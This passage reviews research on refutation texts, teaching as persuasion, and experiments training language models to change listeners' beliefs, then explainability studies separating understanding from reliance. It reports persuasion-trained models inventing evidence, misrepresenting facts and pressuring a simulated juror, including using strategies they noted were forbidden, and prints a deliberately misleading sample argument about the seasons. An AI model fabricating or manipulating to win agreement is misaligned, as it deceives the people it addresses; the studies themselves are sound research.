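The two reviews describe their outcomes differently. Schroeder and Kucera included only studies that measured learning of factual information, and excluded measures of beliefs or opinions. Danielson and colleagues call their main outcome "beliefs", but it was measured with the same kinds of test, such as multiple-choice questions, short answers and essays. A student who writes that Earth's tilt causes the seasons therefore counts as having learned a fact in one review and as holding an accurate belief in the other.

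Neither description is wrong, but the test can't show whether a particular student believes the tilt explanation or is only reporting what her textbook claims. This hardly matters for the seasons, since almost everyone who understands the tilt explanation accepts it. It would matter for evolution, where Kahan found that adding "According to the theory of evolution" to a survey question changed many people's answers.

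In the analysis by Danielson and colleagues, refutation texts helped about as much on open questions, where students had to write or explain something, as on closed ones. This suggests that readers gained more than the ability to recognise a correct sentence, although being able to recall a text does not mean they could apply it to an unfamiliar case.

In a 2025 experiment, *Overcoming Science Misconceptions*, Mason and Geller measured something closer to belief by asking 95 undergraduates whether six common misconceptions about science were true or false. The students then read a refutation text about three of the misconceptions and an expository text about the other three. The expository version of each text was nearly identical to the refutation version but left out the opening passage on the misconception. The students judged the same statements again right after reading and two weeks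 later.

| Share of misconceptions that students judged true | Before reading | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation text | 61% | 21% | 29% |
| Expository text | 66% | 40% | 45% |

Students improved with both texts, but more with the refutation text. Some went back to their old ideas during the two weeks, as Kendeou's model predicts. But both groups kept about four fifths of their improvement, so the advantage of refutation shrank only from 19 points to 16.

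The students also rated how surprising and how confusing each text was on a scale from 1 to 5. Among students who began with a misconception, each extra point of surprise nearly tripled the odds that they gave it up immediately and nearly doubled the odds that they had given it up two weeks later. Confusion made no significant difference. Refutation texts were more surprising, and this statistically accounted for part of their advantage. Mason and Geller suggest that surprised readers pay more attention and so remember the correction better. But they did not assign surprise at random, and they describe this part of the analysis as exploratory. Perhaps the students who were ready to change their minds were the ones who noticed they had been wrong.

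True-or-false questions also give refutation texts an advantage that has little to do with understanding. Someone who reads that it is wrong to think summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun, and then has to judge nearly the same statement, only needs to remember one sentence. Someone who reads an expository text has to infer the answer from an account of tilt and sunlight. A student could remember that the claim is false but forget why, like Pritchard's learner. A better test of comprehension would be to ask what would happen to the seasons if the earth's axis were upright, since the student would have to work out that they would almost disappear.

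### Where refutation falls short

Even on uncontroversial topics, refutation does not change every reader's mind. Mason and Geller's students still judged 21% of the misconceptions true straight after reading the refutations, about a third of the share before. Danielson and colleagues point out that a successful correction may also teach little. A reader who learns that COVID-19 vaccines do not cause infertility may treat this as an isolated fact and know no more than before about how vaccines or viruses work. Correcting a mistake about the greenhouse effect can do more, because people use that idea to explain global warming. Most researchers on conceptual change think that deeper ideas, such as what science is, need longer and more interactive teaching than a single text.

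Refutation also did little to change attitudes. In the seven studies that measured them, the average effect was 0.08, which Danielson and colleagues could not distinguish from zero. A parent may accept that a rumour about a vaccine is false and still dislike the idea of vaccinating her child.

Many researchers expect refutation to work least well when a misconception is tied to a person's identity. In their 2011 review, *Bridging Reading Comprehension and Conceptual Change in Science Education*, Sinatra and Broughton give evolution and climate change as examples of topics that can provoke strong emotions, threaten a student's identity or make her want to keep her existing ideas. They also include the decision to stop calling Pluto a planet, so the attachment need not be religious or political. Some researchers also worried that such readers would argue back and come to believe the misconception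 more strongly, which is known as a backfire effect. Later evidence suggests that backfire effects are rare and small.

There is little direct evidence that refutation texts fail on controversial topics. Danielson and colleagues expected a smaller effect for these topics but found no significant difference. However, their controversial group included zoology, economics and cognitive psychology alongside evolution and climate, so the result is weak evidence about topics tied to people's identity. One influenza study in Schroeder and Kucera's review found almost no benefit (an effect of 0.06), but it was too small to rule out a moderate benefit or some harm. Mason and Geller studied only uncontroversial science topics and call the effect on controversial ones an open question.

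The better reason for doubt comes from classrooms. Lawson and Worsnop's students could learn evolution well and still reject it. A refutation text might similarly help a creationist describe natural selection correctly but leave her view of human origins unchanged. That would be a failure only if the writer wanted her to accept the theory as well as understand it.

### Teaching as persuasion

Some educational researchers have proposed treating teaching as a kind of persuasion. In *Teaching as Persuasion*, Alexander, Fives and colleagues (2002) tried this with sixth and seventh graders (about 11 to 13 years old). The lessons focused on the public controversies over Galileo's discoveries and on how he suffered personally because of them. Teachers led the lessons in some classrooms and students led them in others. The researchers then compared the students' knowledge, beliefs and interest with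 those of students in other science classes.

The persuasion classes differed significantly from the others on all three measures. Teacher-led lessons changed knowledge more than student-led lessons did, but changed beliefs less. This suggests that changing beliefs takes more than conveying knowledge, since otherwise the same kind of lesson should have done better on both measures. The difference may arise because teachers present material more completely, while students who have to make a case themselves end up convincing themselves.

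This is a single study, and classrooms differ in more than who leads the lesson. The comparison with other science classes is weaker still, because a dramatic story about a man in trouble with the authorities might interest pupils however the teacher sees her job. But the result does suggest that a school should choose between the two formats according to its goal. A teacher who wanted pupils to understand the material would have reason to lead the lesson herself, while one who mainly wanted to change their beliefs would have reason to hand it over.

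The metaphor is open to several objections. The definition of persuasion that McKenna adopts requires the other person to have some freedom, but pupils have to attend school, and teachers give them marks. If a pupil agrees in order to get a better mark, her teacher has not persuaded her. The metaphor also fits only some lessons. A child learning her multiplication tables usually has no rival theory to give up, and a class on Ptolemy is not meant to persuade pupils that the sun goes round the earth. More seriously, a teacher who thinks of herself as a persuader may start to judge her lessons by how many pupils agree with her, and might then leave out a difficulty that pupils ought to know about, because it makes them doubtful.

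Defenders can reply that persuading people at least means giving them reasons they are free to reject, which is more respectful than expecting them to write down whatever the teacher says. Posner and colleagues wanted the teacher to act as a Socratic adversary, confronting students with the problems in their ideas but taking care not to become an adversary of the students themselves. They also thought some indoctrination is inevitable when neither teacher nor student is aware of the assumptions behind a science. On that view, a teacher who admits she is trying to change her pupils' minds is safer than one who believes she is only passing on facts.

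Alters, Siegel and Taber disagreed about whether belief is a proper goal for a teacher. The metaphor makes that goal clear but doesn't settle the question.

### The same form in a campaign leaflet

Refutation texts closely resemble a kind of message studied outside schools, in research on persuasion. Researchers distinguish one-sided messages, which contain only arguments for the speaker's conclusion, from two-sided messages, which also mention arguments against it. A two-sided message is refutational if the speaker answers the opposing arguments and non-refutational if she only mentions them.

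Suppose a group campaigning for a new tram line writes in its leaflet, "Some people say the tram will cost too much. It won't. Fares will cover the running costs within five years." The leaflet has the same three parts as the text about the seasons, in the same order. A non-refutational version might read, "The tram will be expensive, but it will also be quick and quiet."

Some of the experiments that Danielson and colleagues analysed compared refutation texts with two-sided texts that left the opposing view unanswered. The researchers expected refutation texts to have a smaller advantage over these than over one-sided texts, but the two advantages did not differ significantly. So a writer who mentions a mistaken idea probably also has to say that it is mistaken and explain why. A campaigner would want to do the same with an objection to the tram.

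Danielson and colleagues describe prebunking, in which a writer warns people about a false claim before they hear it. A health department might tell parents that they will soon hear a rumour that a vaccine causes infertility, and explain that there is no evidence for it. The same message would be a correction for parents who already believe the rumour and a warning for those who have never heard it.

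A refutation text can also argue for a false conclusion. This one argues that the earth's distance from the sun causes the seasons: "Many people think that the tilt of the earth causes the seasons. This is wrong. The tilt stays the same all year, so it can't explain why the weather changes. What changes is the earth's distance from the sun." The tilt does stay the same all year and the distance does change, but the text leaves out that the earth leans towards the sun on one side of its orbit and away from it on the other. None of the steps in Kendeou's model requires the new idea to be true, so we should expect a text like this to persuade some readers who started with the right answer.

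Honest teachers, campaigners and liars can all write refutation texts, so the form is poor evidence of what a writer wants. The choice of what to refute is better evidence, because a writer who cares only about comprehension can correct mistakes about the content of a theory and leave readers to decide whether it is true. Such a writer might say, "Many people think that, according to the theory of evolution, humans descended from chimpanzees. In fact, the theory is that humans and chimpanzees descended from a common ancestor." A creationist could accept both sentences and understand the theory better without coming any closer to believing it. If the writer had begun with "Many people think that God created humans in their present form", the text would have succeeded only if the creationist changed her mind about what happened.

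Campaigners, by contrast, raise an objection if readers already have it in mind and there is a convincing answer. If the tram group can answer the objection about cost but not the one from people whose bedrooms will overlook the track, it will probably address the cost in its leaflet and hope that nobody asks about the bedrooms.

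## What happens when language models are optimised to change beliefs

Developers can optimise a language model to change beliefs by having it argue with thousands of people, measuring how far each one moves towards a chosen conclusion, and training it to use the most effective arguments more often. Campaigners also test arguments on people, but on a much smaller scale. In practice, this kind of training is a target-belief objective, and researchers have begun to measure how it changes what models say.

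### Rewarding a change of mind

To train a model this way, developers need a listener, a way for the listener to report a belief, and a rule that turns the reports into a score. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, use about the simplest rule possible. Their model plays the prosecutor in real trials from London's Old Bailey court, dating from 1674 to 1913, and has to argue from a fixed list of evidence. A second language model plays a juror and says after each of three exchanges how likely it is to convict. The score is

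reward = final probability of conviction − initial probability of conviction

plus a small bonus for using the right format. If the juror moves from 0.1 to 0.7, the prosecutor earns 0.6, whether or not the defendant committed the crime.

Cheng and You also use a language model as the listener. It reads arguments about claims from sources such as debate websites and r/ChangeMyView, and picks one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The speaker's reward is how far the listener moves towards "strongly support". Cheng and You derive this reward from Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory, but in that theory the prosecutor has to report whatever his investigation finds. A language model writing free text has no such constraint, and this reward does not depend on whether what it writes is true.

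Training a model to persuade takes thousands of conversations, so using an AI listener instead of people saves a great deal of money. But the speaker may learn what moves another model instead of what moves people. Cheng and You trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, against a single listener, Llama 3.1 8B. Over three exchanges, the trained speaker moved this listener an average of 0.38 points on the seven-point scale, up from 0.21 before training. It also improved against two listeners not used in training, from 1.34 to about 1.6 with one and from 0.80 to about 0.87 with the other, so it had not learned only what works on its training listener. However, the choice of listener affected the score far more than training did, as the untrained speaker moved the most persuadable listener six times as far as the least persuadable one.

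Cheng and You asked 45 people to review 149 conversations, and the reviewers' judgements suggested that the AI listener changed its mind in reasonable directions and by reasonable amounts. This is some reassurance about the listener, but does not show that the trained speaker could persuade the reviewers.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recorded 56,283 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to change a person's mind about a political issue. They then trained a second copy of GPT-4o as a reward model, to predict from a conversation so far how much the person's opinion would shift. When a persuader model replied to a new person, it wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method did not train the persuader itself. The researchers also tried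 supervised fine-tuning, training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

### What moved 77,000 people

The Levers study is the largest experiment on AI persuasion so far. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the UK talked to one of 19 models, which ranged from small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. Each person first rated their agreement with statements about one of 707 political issues on a scale from 0 to 100. The model then argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. Conversations had to last at least two exchanges and could run to ten, with an average of seven exchanges over nine minutes. Participants then rated the same statements again, and the researchers compared their answers with those of a control group who had no such conversation.

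These ratings measure attitudes to policies, not only beliefs. Conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average. Talking to a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message from it. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computation used to train them. Post-training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's post-training were 3.5 points apart. Using the reward model to choose replies added 2.3 points for open models. It raised the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. For commercial models it added only 0.6 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar for the choice to make much difference. Telling a model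 about the person it was talking to added less than half a point.

In the Levers study, training models to imitate successful conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive. By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* reports that fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased persuasion by about 0.3 standard deviations, while preference tuning on pairs of more and less effective arguments added almost nothing. The 835 American participants in that experiment read texts rather than having conversations, and the small model it used had refused to write persuasively until the researchers fine-tuned it on conspiracy websites. Together, these results suggest that nobody yet has a dependable method for training models to persuade.

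The Levers study also tested eight instructions for the models. The most basic was to be as persuasive as possible. Others named a technique, such as telling stories or deep canvassing, which means drawing out the other person's views before arguing. The most effective instruction, to present plenty of facts and evidence, moved people by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for the basic one. Deep canvassing and appeals to the listener's moral values both did worse than the basic instruction.

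Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations, a measure known as claim density. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Over all the experimental conditions, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasiveness, and for 75% among commercial models.

GPT-4o with web search rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample. But accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose, as the table shows in percentage points.

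| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model chooses replies (open models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Imitating successful conversations (open models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Telling a model to use made-up facts, compared with the ordinary instruction to use facts | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

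Instructing models to use facts also lowered their accuracy. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with this instruction and fewer than 10 otherwise, but the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, people moved by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed moved by 26.5. Models made about 22 claims in each of these conversations, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with fewer than six claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. Listeners heard roughly 15 accurate claims instead of five, and six or seven inaccurate ones instead of one.

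### Models against expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who persuade professionally or competitively. Nearly 7,000 people took part in about 19,000 text conversations without knowing whether their partner was human. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to use facts. In the main experiments, they shifted people's views on ten UK policy questions by about 13 points.

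Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament by 7.2. The best humans were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who moved them by 8.3 points. The debaters chose the issues themselves, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. After two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practise against the model and see what it would have written in their place, the 43 who returned had improved by only a point, which may be chance.

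The researchers suspected that models win because they can deliver more information. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made some of the models write messages as short and as slow as the debaters', the number of claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models' advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. People's ratings of how strong the models' arguments were and how much they had learned from them fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

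Limiting the models reduced their words, speed and claims together, so this experiment cannot isolate the effect of claims. Other results support the claim-density explanation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. After Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the number of claims in each conversation, models and humans did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

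The advantage also appeared in a small decision about money. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased donations by 6.6 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had also disappeared.

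### Why facts persuade

Facts and evidence are also what people expect from an explanation, so a speaker who is trying to produce a particular belief, and can choose among techniques, ends up doing something that looks like teaching. This fits the view that wording is a poor guide to a speaker's aim. It also seems encouraging, since we might prefer people to change their minds because of facts rather than flattery or threats.

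Whether the listeners learned anything depends on why additional claims persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest several explanations but say that their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may give the listener another reason to change her mind. Making many claims may raise the chance of including one that matters to her. Or she may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, in which case she could be persuaded without understanding any of them.

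A comprehension test could help decide this. If people who heard 37 claims could state the main ones and explain how they supported the conclusion, the first reason would look more likely. But neither study reports such a test. In the study with expert persuaders, people rated how much they had learned, and this rating rose as much with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false. Hempel's worry about the feeling of understanding applies to these ratings.

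A listener can hear many facts without being given an explanation. With 37 claims in a conversation of about 14 minutes, the listener gets a new one roughly every 23 seconds. Suppose the group campaigning for a new tram line used such a model. A resident could hear about fares, journey times, noise, exhaust fumes and trams in other cities, and come away in favour of the line. She might still be unable to say which of these facts would stop mattering if few people used the tram. Someone who wanted her to understand would have to slow down and ask her about this.

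Selective use of facts is a separate problem. A model could make all 37 claims truthfully and never mention the people whose bedrooms will overlook the track. It could persuade without lying, as Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does.

Campaigners have always been selective about the facts they present. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that we should compare AI persuasion with the persuasion it replaces, and that people may end up better informed if the AI's claims are more accurate. In their experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less so.

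### A prosecutor that invents evidence

The Levers study mostly changed models' instructions and chose among their replies, whereas Wei and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on 1,121 trials and tested them on another 100. In training, the juror was either neutral, starting at a 0.5 probability of conviction, or stubborn, starting at 0.1.

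Training raised the average shift in the stubborn juror's opinion from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. The juror began at 0.1, so it ended at about 0.96 on average across the test cases, nearly certain of conviction. Its final opinion would therefore have been of little use for telling strong cases from weak ones.

The prosecutor also became less honest. Wei and colleagues had a language model check each argument for 42 persuasion strategies, 11 of which they class as misaligned, such as giving false information, misrepresenting evidence and making threats. After 100 training steps, the number of different misaligned strategies per trial rose by more than a quarter, and invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six with the stubborn juror. Models also became pushier, using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief".

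One of the paper's examples comes from the 1804 trial of Francis Smith for killing Thomas Millwood. The evidence describes weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith, then a village near London. The invented claim is that nobody reported seeing a ghost on the night of the killing. The evidence doesn't establish this, but it sounds like an ordinary detail, so a juror has little reason to question it.

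After training, the models also invented more facts in tasks outside the courtroom, where they played an estate agent or a nutritionist. The larger model invented more than twice as many as before.

Wei and colleagues then tested whether the models recognised that their claims were false. They collected invented claims from different stages of training and asked models from each stage whether the evidence supported them. The further a model was into its training, the more often it accepted the same claims as true. Models also made more mistakes when judging a claim during a trial than when judging it on its own. Some of the invented claims may therefore be errors rather than lies, though they mislead the juror in either case.

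The researchers tried several remedies:

- They explained in the prompt which strategies were acceptable. This reduced misaligned strategies by 6% in the smaller model and 14% in the larger one before reinforcement learning began.
- They first trained the models on honest arguments written by GPT-5.4-mini, which reduced them by 45% and 16%. Reinforcement learning then undid most of the benefit. Models sometimes noted in their reasoning that a strategy was forbidden and used it anyway.
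- They taught the models to recognise invented claims. The models became almost perfect at this but used misaligned strategies about as often as before.
- They subtracted 0.3 from the reward for every misaligned strategy. The number of such strategies then fell by 57% in the smaller model and 55% in the larger one.

The penalty was the only remedy that held up on its own during training. It is large enough that three misaligned strategies would cancel out the 0.9 earned by a perfect performance against the stubborn juror. It also considerably reduced the gain in persuasiveness. The shift in the juror's belief grew by only about a quarter over 200 steps, compared with three quarters for the smaller model without the penalty. Combining the penalty with the honest examples gave the best results. Misaligned strategies fell by 72% in the smaller model and 61% in the larger one, while the shift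 in belief grew by 31% and 49%. Even then, false and distorted claims were harder to get rid of than pressure.

An important weakness of these experiments is that the same language model acted as the juror and checked the strategies, and no people took part. Urging human jurors to update their beliefs might only annoy them.

### Persuading without knowing the listener or the argument

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses a game to test whether a good persuader knows what the other person thinks, as we might expect. Theory of mind is the ability to understand others in terms of what they believe and want, and planning with it means working out how to change someone's beliefs in order to change what they do.

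In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals, for example on AI policy. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust, but the target does not know all of the effects. If the target learns two particular facts, it will switch to the persuader's proposal, but if it learns everything, it will prefer a different one. So the persuader has to find out what the target knows and values, and choose what to tell it.

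The researchers first used a program as the target. It answered questions honestly, volunteered nothing and always made the best choice given what it knew. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from April 2025, won 6% of its games, which is no better than chance, while people won 29%. On average, o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed twice as many facts. When the researchers showed the persuaders what the program knew and wanted, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%, so o3 could use this information but had not gathered it on its own.

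With human targets who could follow their own preferences, o3 did much better. When it wasn't told what the targets thought, it won 43% of its games, compared with 37% for human persuaders, a difference that may be due to chance. When it was told, it won 94%, compared with 54% for humans. In the games where it wasn't told, o3 asked less than one question per game about what the target knew or wanted, and disclosed about five facts. It would have lost many of those games against the program.

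These figures need caution because the 94% comes from only 18 games, and the researchers excluded more than half of the games they ran, mostly because the target's first choice did not match the preferences they had inferred. Human targets are also more helpful than the program, since they mention what they care about without being asked. They were not simply gullible, because in a version where people played a role with assigned preferences, they never ended up with a worse choice than the program would have made from the same facts. The results still support the claim that a persuader can succeed with people by supplying plenty of facts, without first finding out what they think.

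Not asking questions is a bigger problem for a speaker who wants to be understood than for one who wants to persuade. A teacher who never asks cannot discover that a pupil thinks summer comes when the earth is closest to the sun. A refutation text can correct this misconception without anyone asking the pupil about it, because many people share it, but it won't help a pupil with an unusual one.

Persuaders may not need to understand the argument well either. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2026) had language models debate people informally. The models kept up coherent debates and changed the minds of opponents and audiences, although people who knew or suspected they were dealing with an AI were more critical. Yet the models could not show that they understood deeper features of the same debates, such as how good an argument was or whether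 it had supporting premises.

People can use an argument well without being able to analyse it, just as they can speak grammatically without being able to name a subordinate clause. The evidence on models' ability to analyse arguments is also mixed. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) reports that models could partly reproduce the rankings that a formal method gave to arguments in real debates, without being told which arguments supported or attacked which. But their results were unreliable and depended heavily on the length of the debate, the order of the arguments and the model's size. Still, if de Wynter and Yuan are right, a model can persuade people of a conclusion without showing that it understands the case for it.

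### Is the objective to blame for the inaccuracy?

A defender of the target-belief objective could argue that accuracy fell because of how researchers set up these systems. The Levers study gives this argument considerable support. Telling a model to use made-up facts did not make it more persuasive, and once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims, inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones. One of the larger falls in accuracy, 12.5 percentage points, came from OpenAI's own post-training of GPT-4o, which may have had nothing to do with persuasion. The reward model, which did select for belief change, lowered accuracy by only 2.2 percentage points. On this evidence, models made more false claims because they were making more claims, and may have run short of facts they knew. A model that looked up its facts might remain as persuasive while avoiding most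 of the errors.

The Old Bailey results suggest the opposite. False information was among the strategies most strongly associated with a shift in the juror's belief, and reinforcement learning greatly increased its use. Honest strategies such as logical argument were also associated with large shifts, so the model had other ways to persuade the juror, but the reward did not favour them.

Part of the difference probably comes from the listeners, since a language model may be easier to fool than a person. The supply of facts may matter more. On most political questions, either side can find plenty of true things to say. But a prosecutor with little evidence who faces a doubtful juror may run out of true things to say, and can then raise the score only by exaggerating or inventing. If so, the incentive to lie is strongest when the evidence for the chosen conclusion is weak, and a target-belief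 objective sets that conclusion regardless of the evidence.

The fall in accuracy therefore depends heavily on the set-up and is not inevitable. But where training kept a model more honest, it did so because developers had added something to the reward. Listeners did not keep models honest, because people in the study with expert persuaders could rarely tell when a claim was false. Wei and colleagues' penalty also covers only how the prosecutor argues, so a prosecutor that used only true evidence would still get a higher reward for convicting an innocent man than for letting the juror doubt his guilt.

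## Experiments that measure understanding and agreement separately

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far people moved towards a conclusion, but not whether they understood the case for it. Researchers who study how AI systems explain themselves often have to keep the two apart. Suppose a bank's computer program recommends rejecting a loan application and gives the loan officer its reasons. If she rejects it, she may have understood how the program reached its verdict, or she may simply have trusted it. Researchers use four measures to find out more:

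- Prediction: can she say what the program would do with another applicant, or with this one if he found a job?
- Task accuracy: how often are her own decisions right, so that the people she approves repay their loans?
- Reliance: how often does she follow the program, counted separately for the cases where it is right and the cases where it is wrong?
- Self-rated understanding: how well does she think she understands the program, usually on a scale from 1 to 5?

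Three of these measures match the three objectives. Prediction measures comprehension, because she can predict a verdict that she thinks is foolish, just as the historian can predict where Ptolemy would put Mars. Task accuracy fits the accurate-belief objective. Total reliance fits the target-belief objective, because it counts only whether she adopts the program's verdict, right or wrong. Self-rated understanding doesn't reliably measure any of them.

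### Selling a film and describing it

Designers of recommender systems, which suggest films or products, faced this problem early. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney wrote "Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion" for the workshop *Beyond Personalization 2005*. A shop can explain a recommendation to promote the item or to help customers judge whether they would like it.

Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, describe how Bilgic and Mooney tested whether a book recommender's explanations informed users or persuaded them. Users rated a book after reading the explanation, and again after a substitute for reading the book. Tintarev and Masthoff applied the same measure to films in one of their own studies, where people watched each film before rating it again. If a user's two ratings match, the explanation gave her an accurate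 idea of the film, but if the first is much higher, it persuaded her to overrate the film.

Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims for explanations, including persuasiveness (convincing users to try or buy something) and effectiveness (helping them make good decisions). They warn that increasing one can reduce the other, and note that several researchers who meant to measure effectiveness measured something else. Counting how many recommendations people accept usually measures persuasion. Asking people whether an explanation was useful may only measure whether they enjoyed it.

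Bilgic and Mooney's method has weaknesses too. If half the readers expect a film to be two stars better than they find it and the other half expect it to be two stars worse, the average gap is zero, although every reader was misled. Tintarev and Masthoff also advise evaluators to check how ratings are distributed, because where most people give most films three stars, a reader who has learned nothing can guess three and be nearly right.

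It also matters whether an explanation is meant to help the listener understand the system or the subject of its decision. "It is a funny comedy" can help someone choose a film even if the system recommended the film only because people with similar tastes liked it. The sentence describes the film but not the system. A loan officer who learns why a program rejects applicants understands the program better but may know no more about who repays loans.

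### Better understanding, the same decisions

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, tested how well people understood a program that judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. A standard method called SHAP scores each fact about an applicant, such as their savings, by how far it pushed the verdict up or down. The researchers presented these scores either as a chart or as a short story that GPT-4 wrote from them. Sixty-eight people answered four kinds of question, once with a story and once with a chart.

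| Question | With a story | With a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which one-sentence summary best describes why the applicant got this verdict? | 83.8% correct | 33.8% correct |
| If two facts about the applicant changed, how would that affect the program's decision? | 64.7% correct | 48.5% correct |
| Which statement matches the story or chart? | 67.6% correct | 61.7% correct |
| Would you grant the loan? | 44.1% decided as the program did | 44.1% decided as the program did |

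The question about changed facts is the best evidence of comprehension, because people had to work out something the story did not state. The much larger gap on the summary question is harder to interpret. Martens and colleagues had told GPT-4 to end every story with a summary, so readers may only have had to recognise it. The difference on matching statements could easily be due to chance.

Stories therefore helped people understand the program but did not make them agree with it more often. The evidence on agreement is weaker, because with only 68 people the experiment could have missed a difference of ten points in either direction. Everyone also saw some explanation, so the experiment can't show whether charts and stories both increased agreement compared with a verdict with no explanation.

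A convincing story can also be inaccurate. In one example that Martens and colleagues published, the applicant rents his home, but GPT-4's story has him living in his own house. In a separate survey, members of the public judged the stories convincing interpretations 93% of the time. Data scientists did so 78% of the time, but only 39% of them said the stories made them more confident in their own understanding. Five complained that the stories made assumptions beyond the facts.

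### Four versions of the same advice

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) checked people's decisions against the facts, which Martens and colleagues had not done for loan decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* describes their experiment with 320 people. Half of them read facts about American adults and judged whether each earned more than about $108,000 a year. The other half judged whether secondary-school students had passed a course. Everyone saw predictions from GPT-4o, which were right roughly 70% of the time, and learned after each decision whether it was correct.

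The researchers divided the participants for each task into four groups of 40:

- One group saw only the prediction.
- One saw the prediction with a neutrally worded explanation.
- One saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written "using a persuasive style".
- One saw an explanation in a "propaganda and logical fallacies style".

The propaganda versions were not subtle. One described a 28-year-old manager as "wielding her four-year college degree like a sword of triumph".

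Marusich and colleagues preregistered the prediction that as explanations grew more persuasive, people would follow GPT-4o more often and be right less often. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reliance rose, but the increase was statistically significant only for neutral explanations. It was borderline for mildly persuasive ones and smaller still for propaganda, perhaps because readers found the propaganda unconvincing. Explanations also made no clear difference to how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

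It may seem odd that people could follow a fairly good adviser more often without doing better. When Marusich and colleagues separated the cases in which GPT-4o was right from those in which it was wrong, they found that explanations had increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. For a decision with two options,

accuracy = q × r + (1 − q) × (1 − w)

where q is how often the system is right, r is how often the person follows it when it is right, and w is how often she follows it when it is wrong. Take an invented case in which q is 0.7. A person who follows 85% of right predictions and 65% of wrong ones is correct 70% of the time. If an explanation raises those figures to 88% and 72%, she follows the system more often in total, but she is still correct 70% of the time. The gap between r and w, which measures how well she can tell good advice from bad, has shrunk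 from 20 points to 16.

Marusich and colleagues made this comparison after the main analysis and present it as exploratory. The same caution applies to their finding that about 30% of people given only a prediction or a neutral explanation were more accurate than GPT-4o, compared with about 23% of those given persuasive explanations. This difference may be due to chance. The researchers did not test whether anyone understood how GPT-4o made its predictions.

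The neutral explanations were neutral only in tone, because GPT-4o had to give its prediction before explaining it and so argued for an answer it had already given. In its neutral explanation for the 28-year-old manager, it acknowledged that she worked only 28 hours a week, then suggested that bonuses and stock options could make up for it. That explanation would give little help to someone trying to work out whether the prediction might be wrong. An explanation meant to help readers understand would also have to include the facts that pointed the other way and how often predictions about such people are wrong.

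### Explanations that readers can check

Explanations sometimes help people catch a system's mistakes. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment using questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and recovered from its mistakes 27.5% of the time. With explanations written by a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. With explanations written by human experts, they were 68.3% and 36.2%.

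The task probably explains much of the difference from Marusich and colleagues' result. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, so she can notice a step that does not follow. A list of facts about a student does not settle whether he passed, however carefully she reads it. Even on the LSAT, people with the best explanations left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

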